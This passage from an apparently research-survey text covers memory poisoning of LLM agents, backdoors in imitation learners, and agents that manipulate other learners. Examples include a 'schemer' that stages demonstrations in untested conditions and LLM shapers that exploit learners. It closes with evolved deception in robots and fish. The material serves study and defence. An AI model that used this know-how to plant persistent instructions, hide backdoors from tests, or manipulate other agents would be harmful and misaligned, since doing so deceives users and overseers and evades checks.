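| Whole attack succeeded | 41–74% | 0–1% | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The models ignored planted memories more often when the user's request was less related to them, even when the memories were in the models' context. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a planted memory has the most effect when it looks like useful background for the task, because the model can then follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

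The wide range for tool use comes mainly from the first stage, storing the memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 stored 97% of the planted memories meant to influence its later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. But when the researchers put such a memory into Claude's context, Claude acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Claude was therefore protected mostly by not storing the memories.

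### What happens to a planted memory over time

An agent's memory keeps changing after an attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked one planted instruction through long series of tasks in five memory systems. The agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, encountered the instruction once, in a tool's output, and then carried on with ordinary work such as handling email, travel bookings and payments. The paper measured the share of later tasks in which the agent followed the instruction. It also tested instructions that another model had optimized for each memory system.

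| Memory system | Plain instruction | Optimized instruction | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The last column shows attacks on a memory that already held about 50 conversations. Its tasks also came from four domains, which by itself lowers the figures somewhat. A low share of tasks can still mean that many users are affected. With Memora, the agent obeyed the instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the series.

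The systems differ because they process what they store in different ways. Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction, but its searches return extracted facts about how things are related, which often didn't include the instruction. Even when the agent retrieved planted content, it followed the plain instruction in only 14 to 24% of tasks. For Letta, optimizing the instruction raised this rate from 24% to 64%, while the retrieval rate rose much less.

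The planted content also spread within the memory. An agent that obeys the planted instruction may store a record of doing so and later retrieve that record along with the original. The new record accurately describes the agent's own behaviour, so the agent now has a genuine example of the bad behaviour to copy. Deleting the original would leave the new record in place, and a filter that rejected outside material would let it through. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories can make the instruction look like an established requirement.

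In four of the five systems, the effect weakened as more sessions passed. In the fifth, Letta, the agent still obeyed the planted instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta keeps a core memory that the agent sees in every session, which may explain both this persistence and the 0% in the last column of the table. When harmless conversations came first, they may have influenced what entered the core memory, and the planted instruction usually did not last.

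Much of the fading happens because genuine records compete with the planted one for retrieval. Suppose an agent retrieves the three records most similar to its task, and each genuine record independently has a 2% chance of being more similar than the planted one. The agent retrieves the planted record 68% of the time when there are 100 genuine records, but only 0.3% of the time when there are 500. If the planted record fits the task so well that each genuine record has only a 0.2% chance of being more similar, the agent still retrieves it 92% of the time among 500. A planted record can therefore keep affecting the tasks it fits best for a long time, even after it has stopped affecting others.

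### How much, how far and how long

| Learner | Amount falsified | Where the effect appears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a reward | 10% of trajectories | Wherever the misjudged feature matters | Until the learner infers the reward again from clean data |
| Clones behaviour | 2.3% of images | Where the trigger appears | Until the learner trains again on clean data |
| Reuses stored experience | 9% of records, or one observation | Mostly in related tasks | Until somebody deletes it or other memories crowd it out |

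These shares are hard to compare because they count different things. A more useful measure is how much of the evidence for a particular decision is false. A learner that infers a single reward from all its data gives a falsified trajectory about the same influence as a genuine one, so a 10% share of falsified trajectories moves it about a tenth of the way toward the reward they imply. Only 2.3% of the cloner's images were false, but they were the only images with a patch, so they made up all its evidence about what to do when a patch appears. Srivastava and He's false records were between these two cases, making up 9% of the agent's memory but about half of what it saw when it chose how to act.

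Adding genuine demonstrations therefore protects a learner only if they cover the situations the attacker has chosen. Ten times as many ordinary laps would not have taught the racing policy to ignore the patch, because none would have contained it. But if a learner averages over all its demonstrations, ten times as many genuine ones would reduce the damage to roughly a tenth.

The durations are for learners that do not correct themselves. Neither Alipanah nor Kalra and colleagues let the final policy continue learning from its own reward after deployment. Keßler and colleagues' learners kept learning this way, and the influence of an outdated expert wore off. A false reward weight or a backdoor might wear off too if acting on it reduces the learner's reward, but only in situations that the learner meets. The learner gets no penalty for responding to a backdoor's trigger if the trigger never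 appears.

### Outsiders and fellow agents

In all five studies, the attacker is an outsider that tampers with what the learner receives. Alipanah and Pant's attacker only wants the learner to do badly, while the attacker in Kalra and colleagues' study wants to make it fail on demand. The attackers in the memory studies sometimes benefit, for example when a planted preference directs a user's purchases to a certain brand. But no attacker shares an environment with the learner, so none gives up reward to produce a demonstration. Alipanah's suggestions for future work include a traitor in a cooperative team and a competitor that "helps" an opponent learn a strategy that is easy to exploit.

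The averaging formula also applies to a demonstrator with goals of its own, provided that its utility $U$ depends on the same feature counts as the reward:

$$U_{\text{learned}} = (1-\delta)\,U_{\text{expert}} + \delta\,U_{\text{shown}}$$

If a learner matches feature counts, a demonstrator pursuing its own interests does best by showing the behaviour it wants the learner to adopt, as far as it can without arousing suspicion. If it values that behaviour 6 units more than the expert's and supplies 10% of the data, it gains 0.6 units. The learner's loss depends on how far their interests differ, and may be much smaller than the loss from an attack aimed at maximum harm.

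An agent usually cannot edit another agent's records, but it may be able to mislead a learner without doing so. Kalra and colleagues point out that a physical object could serve as a trigger. An agent that carried such an object whenever it took a certain action would create a false association between the two in the learner's own recordings. An agent could also add self-serving runs to a shared memory. The owner of a language model would have a similar motive if it wanted the models that others train on its outputs to turn out worse.

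Unlike the outsiders, a fellow agent takes a loss on the runs it stages. In the foraging example, the schemer lost 21 units on three staged trips to patch A and recovered them by the fourth later round, because the learner saw no other trips. Suppose the learner instead clones 300 trips, made up of the three staged ones and 297 genuine trips to patch B. If it reproduces the proportions in its data, it will go to A in 1% of rounds. The schemer then gains an average of 0.06 units a round and needs 350 rounds to recover its loss.

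The schemer can do better by staging its trips in conditions that the other demonstrators never covered. Suppose one round in ten is foggy, and all 297 genuine trips took place in clear weather. If the schemer stages its three trips in fog and the learner distinguishes fog from clear weather, those trips are its only data on foggy rounds, so it will go to A in every foggy round. The schemer then gains 0.6 units a round on average and recovers its loss after 35 rounds. A test in clear weather would not reveal the problem.

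## Can an agent steer a learner simply by how it plays?

A demonstrator that shares a game with a learner can steer the learner without staging a run or contributing a record. The demonstrator's moves affect the learner's reward, and a learner that goes by its own reward will adapt to them. The display $D$ consists of the demonstrator's moves in rounds that count for both agents, and the cost $C$ is the reward it gives up by not choosing the move with the highest immediate reward. The demonstrator plays this way to change what the learner learns, whereas other agents may change their play to hide their goals from an observer.

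### Teaching by playing

In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz studied how an agent that knows a game can teach a reinforcement learner that plays it too. Both agents have two actions, and the demonstrator wants the learner to settle on action 1. These are the learner's payoffs:

| | Demonstrator plays I | Demonstrator plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | $a$ | $b$ |
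| Learner plays 2 | $c$ | $d$ |

If $a > c$ or $b > d$, the demonstrator can steer the learner to action 1 by always playing the action against which action 1 yields more than action 2. If $c$ and $d$ are both larger than $a$ and $b$, nothing the demonstrator does will work, because the worst result of action 2 is better than the best result of action 1. The foraging game is an example of this second case, because patch B always yields more for the learner than patch A.

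*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies the same limit in environments with many states. The attacker tries to make a learner adopt a chosen policy by changing only how another agent behaves, and is penalized more the further that agent departs from its usual policy. This attack is sometimes impossible, whereas an attacker that could rewrite the learner's rewards without limit would always succeed. Deciding whether the attack is possible is NP-hard.

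The difficult but teachable case is $c > a > d > b$, which gives the learner the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Action 1 is to cooperate and action 2 is to defect, and defecting pays more whatever the demonstrator does. Brafman and Tennenholtz used $a = 10$, $b = -13$, $c = 13$ and $d = -6$. A demonstrator that always plays the same action teaches the learner to defect. But if it can predict the learner's next action, it can choose the same one. The learner then gets 10 for cooperating and −6 for defecting, and learns to cooperate.

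Their simplest learner kept one estimate $q$ for each action. After taking action $x$ and receiving reward $R$, it updated

$$q(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(x) + \alpha R$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. It then chose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where a higher "temperature" $\tau$ makes the choice more random. Because this learner's behaviour depends only on its two estimates, teaching it is a planning problem in which the estimates are the state. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible estimates into about 40,000 states and computed a nearly optimal teaching policy, which took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. At low temperatures, the learner cooperated almost always. Two such learners playing each other reached about 80% cooperation at best.

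A second learner also remembered the previous round and took future rewards into account. Planning against it in the same way would have required about $10^{18}$ states, but tit-for-tat, a simple rule that repeats the other player's last move, worked well. Since this learner could connect defecting with the punishment one round later, it cooperated almost 100% of the time at temperatures above 3. Tit-for-tat did poorly against the first learner, which did not remember the move that led to the punishment.

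In another game, two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds. They earn more the further it moves, but pushing hard takes effort. The demonstrator's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Learner pushes hard | Learner pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator pushes hard | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Demonstrator pushes gently | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

Two ordinary learners made only 7,618 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000. A demonstrator that always pushes gently teaches the learner to push hard, because the learner then earns 2 instead of 1, but the pair can make at most 10,000 hard pushes this way. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore had the demonstrator push gently for $K$ rounds and then switch to pushing hard. With a well-chosen $K$, the learner kept pushing hard most of the time, and the pair made far more hard pushes than when the demonstrator always pushed gently.

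This result is surprising because, after the switch, the learner would get 6 for a gentle push and only 3 for a hard one. It doesn't discover this because its estimates change slowly ($\alpha = 0.001$) and it rarely pushes gently. Suppose that at the switch its estimates are 1.9 for hard and 0.5 for gentle, and the temperature is 0.5. It then pushes gently about 6% of the time. Each gentle push raises the gentle estimate by 0.0055 and each hard push raises the hard estimate by only 0.0011, but hard pushes are 16 times as common, so the gap widens. If the demonstrator had switched when the estimates were 1.0 and 0.6, the learner would have pushed gently 31% of the time and the gap would have closed. This fits the sharp change in performance that Brafman and Tennenholtz saw around the best $K$.

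The demonstrator here aimed to move the block as far as possible. A demonstrator that cared only about its own payoff would push gently in every round and never switch, collecting 6 and leaving the learner with 2.

### What a player can get by committing

The 6 units are the Stackelberg value of the block-pushing game, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy to which the other responds optimally. If the demonstrator may mix its actions with probabilities $\alpha$, and $u_D$ and $u_L$ are the two players' payoffs, then

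$$V = \max_{\alpha,\,b}\; u_D(\alpha, b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \in \arg\max_{b'} u_L(\alpha, b').$$

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how this value compares with what a demonstrator can earn from a learner over many rounds. They measure the quality of learning by regret, the difference between what the learner earned in $T$ rounds and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves:

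$$\text{Regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_L(a_t, b) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the demonstrator's and learner's actions in round $t$. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret approaches zero.

Against any such learner, the demonstrator can get an average payoff as close to $V$ as it likes. It plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is better for the learner than any other by some small margin. Each round in which the learner responds differently then adds at least this margin to its expected regret. Since the regret grows more slowly than $T$, so does the number of such rounds. The demonstrator needs to know the payoffs, but not the learner's algorithm. The proof assumes that the learner has no action for which some mix of its other actions always does at least as well.

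In the foraging game, the Stackelberg value is only 6 units, which the demonstrator gets by sharing patch B with the learner.

### Changing play over time

Commitment is not always the best a demonstrator can do. Many no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", which means that they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind that of another. The widely used multiplicative weights algorithm, which shifts probability towards actions with higher past payoffs, is one of them. Deng and colleagues give a game in which a demonstrator can exploit this reliance on past totals. It chooses a row and the learner chooses a column, and the demonstrator's payoff again comes first:

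| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the original, the 0.1 is a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.) The demonstrator does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which gives the demonstrator −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, Right gives it at most 0. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

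Now suppose that the demonstrator plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always takes the column with the highest total so far. The table shows what each column would have earned the learner:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right, from about here on |
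| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The demonstrator earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 450, for a total of 900, or 0.9 a round. In the original game, its average approaches 1. The demonstrator uses the first 550 rounds to give Middle such a bad record that it takes the remaining 450 to recover. Middle is the learner's best reply throughout those 450 rounds, but the learner avoids it because of that record. Deng and colleagues prove that the same two-phase plan works against every mean-based learner.

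### Learners that hold the manipulator to its commitment value

The learner in this example has no regret at all. It earned 50 units from Left in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds, and got nothing from Right, so its total is 0. The best single column would also have earned 0. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 450 units. Swap regret is a measure that counts this loss. It compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, according to some rule $\sigma$:

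$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\sigma} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_L(a_t, \sigma(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\big)$$

Deng and colleagues prove that a demonstrator cannot average more than $V$ in the long run against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. We can group the rounds by the action the learner took. In the rounds where it played $b$, the demonstrator's moves average to some mix. If swap regret is negligible, $b$ is close to a best response to that mix, since otherwise the learner would have gained by replacing $b$ with another action in all of those rounds. By the definition of $V$, the demonstrator then earns at most about $V$ per round in that group. The same bound holds for every group, and therefore for the whole game.

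A learner with only two actions needs no special algorithm to avoid swap regret. The gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second, so a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. A forager facing a no-regret learner therefore cannot average more than 6 units, however it varies its trips. A demonstrator also cannot average more than $V$ against a no-regret learner in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. For other games, a method by Blum and Mansour converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

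*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states the converse, that a no-regret algorithm which nobody can manipulate must also have no swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm with no swap regret may take very long to bring the demonstrator's payoff down to $V$. It also notes that the guarantee requires stronger conditions when players have private information or move in several stages.

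A learner can benefit from being manipulable. According to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), in some games about contracts both sides earn more if the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. A designer who cares about the learner's reward should therefore check whether the demonstrator's extra payoff comes at the learner's expense.

The guarantee also covers only one learner at a time. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes two learners that each want to match the demonstrator's choice of 0 or 1, while the demonstrator wants them to disagree with each other. Both run the same no-swap-regret algorithm, so they always choose 1 with the same probability $p$, but they draw independently. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 1/2$. The demonstrator can keep $p$ almost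 exactly at $1/2$ by alternating between 0 and 1. If it flips a coin each round instead, chance runs of 0s or 1s push $p$ away from $1/2$, and any other fixed strategy does no better.

Collina and colleagues prove only a tiny advantage for alternating, about 0.00001 a round, though a rough calculation puts the true figure nearer 0.015. The learners lose nothing, since each matches the demonstrator half the time either way. The example still shows that learners can be manipulated jointly even when each has its own guarantee. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this if all the learners use them. These algorithms require the learners to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, a set of strategies from which no learner would gain by deviating alone. They also prove that this computational burden is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption about which problems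 computers can solve efficiently. Learners that shared secret random numbers could act as a single player and avoid the problem, but competing firms may not trust one another enough to do so, and regulators often restrict such contact.

### How hard it is to find the best manipulation

The two-phase plan is simple because the game is small. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) showed that finding a nearly optimal plan is intractable in general, even for a demonstrator that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff. The result holds for a broad class of mean-based learners. Earlier work had proved it for multiplicative weights, with a demonstrator that could not randomize.

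The proof encodes a hard puzzle as a game. The puzzle is to find a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. For each point, the learner has an action that pays the demonstrator. The demonstrator first has to spend unpaid rounds "activating" the point, which raises the learner's running total for that action. It can then collect payments until the total has fallen again. If it activates two linked points, the total for an alarm action rises too, and the learner switches to the alarm, which pays the demonstrator nothing. A plan that earns a lot must activate many points with no links between them, so anyone who could find such plans efficiently could solve the puzzle.

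This hardness gives a learner little protection, because it concerns the worst case and nearly optimal plans, and a manipulator may settle for any plan that beats honest play. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easy. They also show that the difficulty disappears in zero-sum games, where a demonstrator that plays its best reply to the learner's current probabilities falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's regret.

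A demonstrator that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover the best commitment by playing. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a 2023 result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that, in some games, this takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner but far fewer against one with no swap regret. Mean-based learners are easier to exploit, but they can be harder to learn about because they react to their whole history, so each new experiment may have to outweigh all the earlier rounds.

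### Copying whoever did best

The learners discussed so far respond to their own payoffs and do not copy anyone. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010), a working paper published in a journal in 2012, examines a learner that copies the other player in a symmetric two-player game. If the other player earned strictly more in the last round, the imitator copies that player's action. Otherwise, it repeats its own. The idea came from an experiment in which people played a market game against computers that used various learning rules and, on average, easily beat every rule except this one.

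Whether an opponent can exploit the imitator depends on the relative payoff,

$$\Delta(x, y) = u(x, y) - u(y, x),$$

which is how much more a player earns with action $x$ than the opponent does with action $y$. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can increase its lead without limit if and only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In such a game, there is some set of actions in which every action loses to another one in the same set. The reason is that the imitator adopts each action that beats it. To win again, the opponent needs an action that beats its own last winner. With a finite number of actions, it can only keep this up by going round in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors itself, it plays paper against rock, scissors against paper, then rock against scissors, and wins every round.

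Many games contain no such cycle. With two actions, at most one can beat the other, so the opponent wins at most one round. Cycles are also impossible in any game where the relative payoff has the form $\Delta(x, y) = f(x) - f(y)$. Each action then has a fixed score, the higher score always wins, and a series of small wins adds up to no more than one large win. Duersch and colleagues show that games of this form include standard models of public goods, shared resources, arms races and competition between two firms with linear demand.

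An imitator that compares payoffs is safe in the foraging game because the game is symmetric and has only two actions. If the imitator is at patch A and the demonstrator is at B, the imitator sees that the demonstrator gets 12 units while it gets 5, so it moves to B. If the demonstrator then walks to A to set a bad example, the imitator sees that the demonstrator now gets 5 while it gets 12, so it stays at B. The staged trips worked on a learner that copied the demonstrator's actions without comparing results. The imitator's safety depends on seeing the other player's true payoff.

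"Unbeatable" also refers only to the difference between the players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Brafman and Tennenholtz used, suppose the imitator starts by cooperating and its opponent defects once. The opponent gets 13 and the imitator −13, and the imitator defects from then on. If the opponent keeps defecting, both get −6 a round when they could have had 10. The imitator has fallen behind only once, but both players have lost a great deal, so an opponent that cares about its own total would have kept cooperating.

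### Optimising through the other's learning step

When both players are neural networks, neither can list the other's possible estimates as Brafman and Tennenholtz did. In opponent shaping, an agent instead takes the other's next learning step into account when it computes its own. The best-known method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent tries to raise

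$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

its reward after the other agent has taken one ordinary learning step of size $\eta$. That step depends on $\theta_1$, because the first agent's behaviour affects what the second learns. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) spells out the resulting first-order update for losses. For rewards, with a step size $\delta$ for the LOLA agent, it is

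$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\Big(\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\Big).$$

The first term is ordinary learning. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how the first agent would benefit from changes in the second agent, and the matrix of mixed derivatives measures how the first agent can redirect the second agent's learning step.

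In an invented example, two agents each have one parameter, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, representing their levels of effort. The second agent is rewarded for matching the first, so $V_2 = -\tfrac12(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$. The first agent benefits from the other's effort but is penalized for its own, so $V_1 = \theta_2 - \tfrac12\theta_1^2$. An ordinary learner in the first role follows the gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 = -\theta_1$ and lowers its effort to zero. The second agent's effort also falls to zero, and $V_1$ is 0. For a LOLA agent, the extra term equals $\eta$, so its effort settles at $\theta_1 = \eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, both efforts end at 0.5 and $V_1$ is 0.375. The first agent would do best by committing to an effort of 1, which would raise $V_1$ to 0.5. The LOLA agent stops short of this because it accounts for only one step of the other agent's learning.

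Two independent learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, whereas two LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat. However, LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner that isn't doing any shaping. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA's extra term can push the agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have already reached. LOLA also needs to know the other agent's learning rule. More recent methods drop this requirement and let an agent find out by trial and error how its play changes the other agent over several updates.

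### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, played simple games by answering with a single word. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner saw the previous round's moves and updated its weights after every episode to increase its own reward. The demonstrator, or "shaper", updated only after the whole trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes, and its prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes. Its training could therefore reinforce moves that reduced its reward in one episode but changed the learner's behaviour in the next.

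After training, each pair played 100 games. The last column of the table gives the Stackelberg value of a single round, which follows from the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 unit from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does.

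| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |

The result for chicken is what commitment theory predicts. The shaper quickly stopped swerving, and the learner's best reply was to swerve. In the other two games, the shaper earned far more than the Stackelberg value. The results of Deng and colleagues rule this out in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. Part of the difference could come from memory, since these players can react to earlier rounds. But a learner that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma would get at least 1 a round, and if the learner gets at least 1, the shaper can get at most about 3.67. The shaper got 3.96 because the learner kept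 cooperating with a partner that nearly always defected.

During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly until it was exploiting the learner almost completely. By then, the learner may have defected too rarely to discover that defecting brought a higher reward, as with the block-pusher that seldom tried a gentle push. In that case, the shaper's success was due as much to the learner's poor exploration as to the shaper's skill, and a learner that kept testing its alternatives would be harder to exploit.

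Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's advantage came from seeing more of the game's history. When they gave one of two ordinary learners a count of earlier outcomes in the episode, both still ended up defecting. The shaper also succeeded against learners that started out either more or less inclined to cooperate. Its advantage shrank when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, with the shaper scoring 3.50 to the learner's 0.53.

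The same training helped the learner when the two agents' interests were closer. In stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag, but one that tries alone gets nothing. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30, while a shaper and its learner both reached 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation, the learner's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. These results come from small games with one small model, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that agents able to talk might influence each other differently.

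### Influence without any effect on reward

All of these methods rely on the demonstrator's ability to affect the learner's rewards. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary without that ability. The adversary can only add a message to what the learner observes, and the message depends only on the current state. The adversary cannot hide anything, change the rewards or see what the learner does. A learner with a separate table entry for every state would be immune, because the message adds no information about the state. But a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so a message that appears in one state can alter what the network does in others. Lu and colleagues trained adversaries that used this to make learners perform worse, or better, during training. Some adversaries also chose messages during training that let them control the learner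 with further messages afterwards.

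## Do agents learn to deceive those who watch them?

The agents in the last section learned to influence others because researchers trained them in a set-up that rewarded influence. Agents that merely compete for a resource also have a reason to hide what they know or to display something false. Experiments with evolving robots show that competition alone can make agents hide information, but the evidence that it makes them actively mislead others is weaker.

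### Robots whose lights revealed the food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) let simulated robots evolve in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was close enough to detect the paper disc underneath. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which used no resources and was visible to the other robots. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

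A small neural network controlled each robot. Its weights started at random values and stayed fixed during the robot's life. After each generation, the researchers selected 20% of the robots and recombined and mutated their weights to produce the next. They ran each version of the experiment 20 times, with 100 groups of ten robots evolving for 500 generations. The robots in a group were either identical or unrelated, depending on the version, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or the members of the best groups.

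| Robots in a group | Selection of | Effect of blue lights on average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Groups | Higher |
| Identical | Individuals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Groups | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Lower |

Robots that were related or were scored as a group evolved useful signals. Some populations lit up near the food and approached blue light, while others lit up near the poison and avoided blue light. Unrelated robots that competed as individuals tended to emit light far from the food. They still approached blue light in 17 of the 20 repetitions, and they scored lower than robots with disabled lights.

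Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. At first the robots emitted light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there, and approaching blue light helped robots find the food. Once robots approached blue light, a robot could reduce the crowding at the food by emitting light elsewhere.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process generation by generation. They divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them by the amount of blue light. If $p_q$ is the share of time that the food lay in the quadrant with rank $q$, the information in the light is

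$$I = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q}{\ln 4}.$$

$I$ is 0 if the light is unrelated to the direction of the food and 1 if it reveals that direction perfectly. $I$ peaked at about 0.12, the value it would have if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

| Generation | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots emit light at random |
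| 16 | The information in the light peaks |
| 16 to 46 | The information falls sharply |
| 36 to 200 | Robots become less attracted to blue light |
| From 53 | Robots emit much less light near the food than near the poison |

The information that the robots' light gave about the food's location fell but never reached zero. Mitri and colleagues explain that a robot emitting light at the food loses out only if others respond to the light. As the light became less informative, the robots responded to it less, so selection against emitting it weakened. Mutation kept producing robots that did emit it. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there.

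Even a low rate of emission can reveal the food when many robots are there. Robots near the food each emitted light about 12% of the time, so eight of them would produce about one light on average, always near the food. Two robots still searching might each emit light half the time, which also averages one light, but it could be anywhere in the arena. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, emission near the food fell to 8%. The light stayed as informative as before because the robots had also become better at finding food, so more of them gathered there.

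These later results make "deceptive" a slightly misleading description. The light still pointed towards the food on average. If it had pointed away, selection would eventually have favoured robots that avoided the light. Competition mainly made the robots hide information, although a light far from the food could still draw a competitor the wrong way. None of this required a robot to represent what others believed, or even to learn during its lifetime.

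### Fish that change their choice when a rival watches

Male Atlantic mollies, small fish that bear live young, face a similar conflict. They copy one another's choice of mate, and when a rival copies a male's choice, that male may father fewer of the female's young. In *Male fish deceive competitors about mating preferences* (2008), Martin Plath and colleagues studied how males respond to this risk. They let a male choose between two females, then repeated the test. In half of the tanks, a second male watched the repeat test from a clear cylinder.

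According to Science News' *Fish lie*, 90% of male fish made their first advance to the larger of two females when no rival was present; larger females have more young. With a rival watching, 90% turned first to the smaller female. Males tested again without a rival kept their original preference. The watched males also became less active and no longer preferred either female overall.

The ecologist Stephen Ellner told Science News that the paper would have been stronger if it had shown an effect on the watching male. Witte, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2018) looked for such an effect in *Test of the Deception Hypothesis in Atlantic Mollies Poecilia mexicana*. They measured how long each male stayed near the larger and the smaller female, then let the watching male choose between the same two females. The table gives the number of males, out of 20, that spent more time near the larger female.

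| Male tested | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing male, rival in view | 17 | 11 |
| Choosing male, rival hidden | 16 | 11 |
| Choosing male, no rival | 16 | 13 |
| Rival that had watched | 17 | 13 |
| Rival whose view was blocked | 16 | 16 |

Witte and colleagues conclude that the rivals copied the pretended choice. Rivals that could watch shifted their preference and those with a blocked view did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly. The choosing males also changed about as much with a hidden rival as with a visible one, so something other than being watched may have weakened their preference. The results were clearer when females chose between males. The females kept their preference when the other female was hidden and lost it when she was in view.

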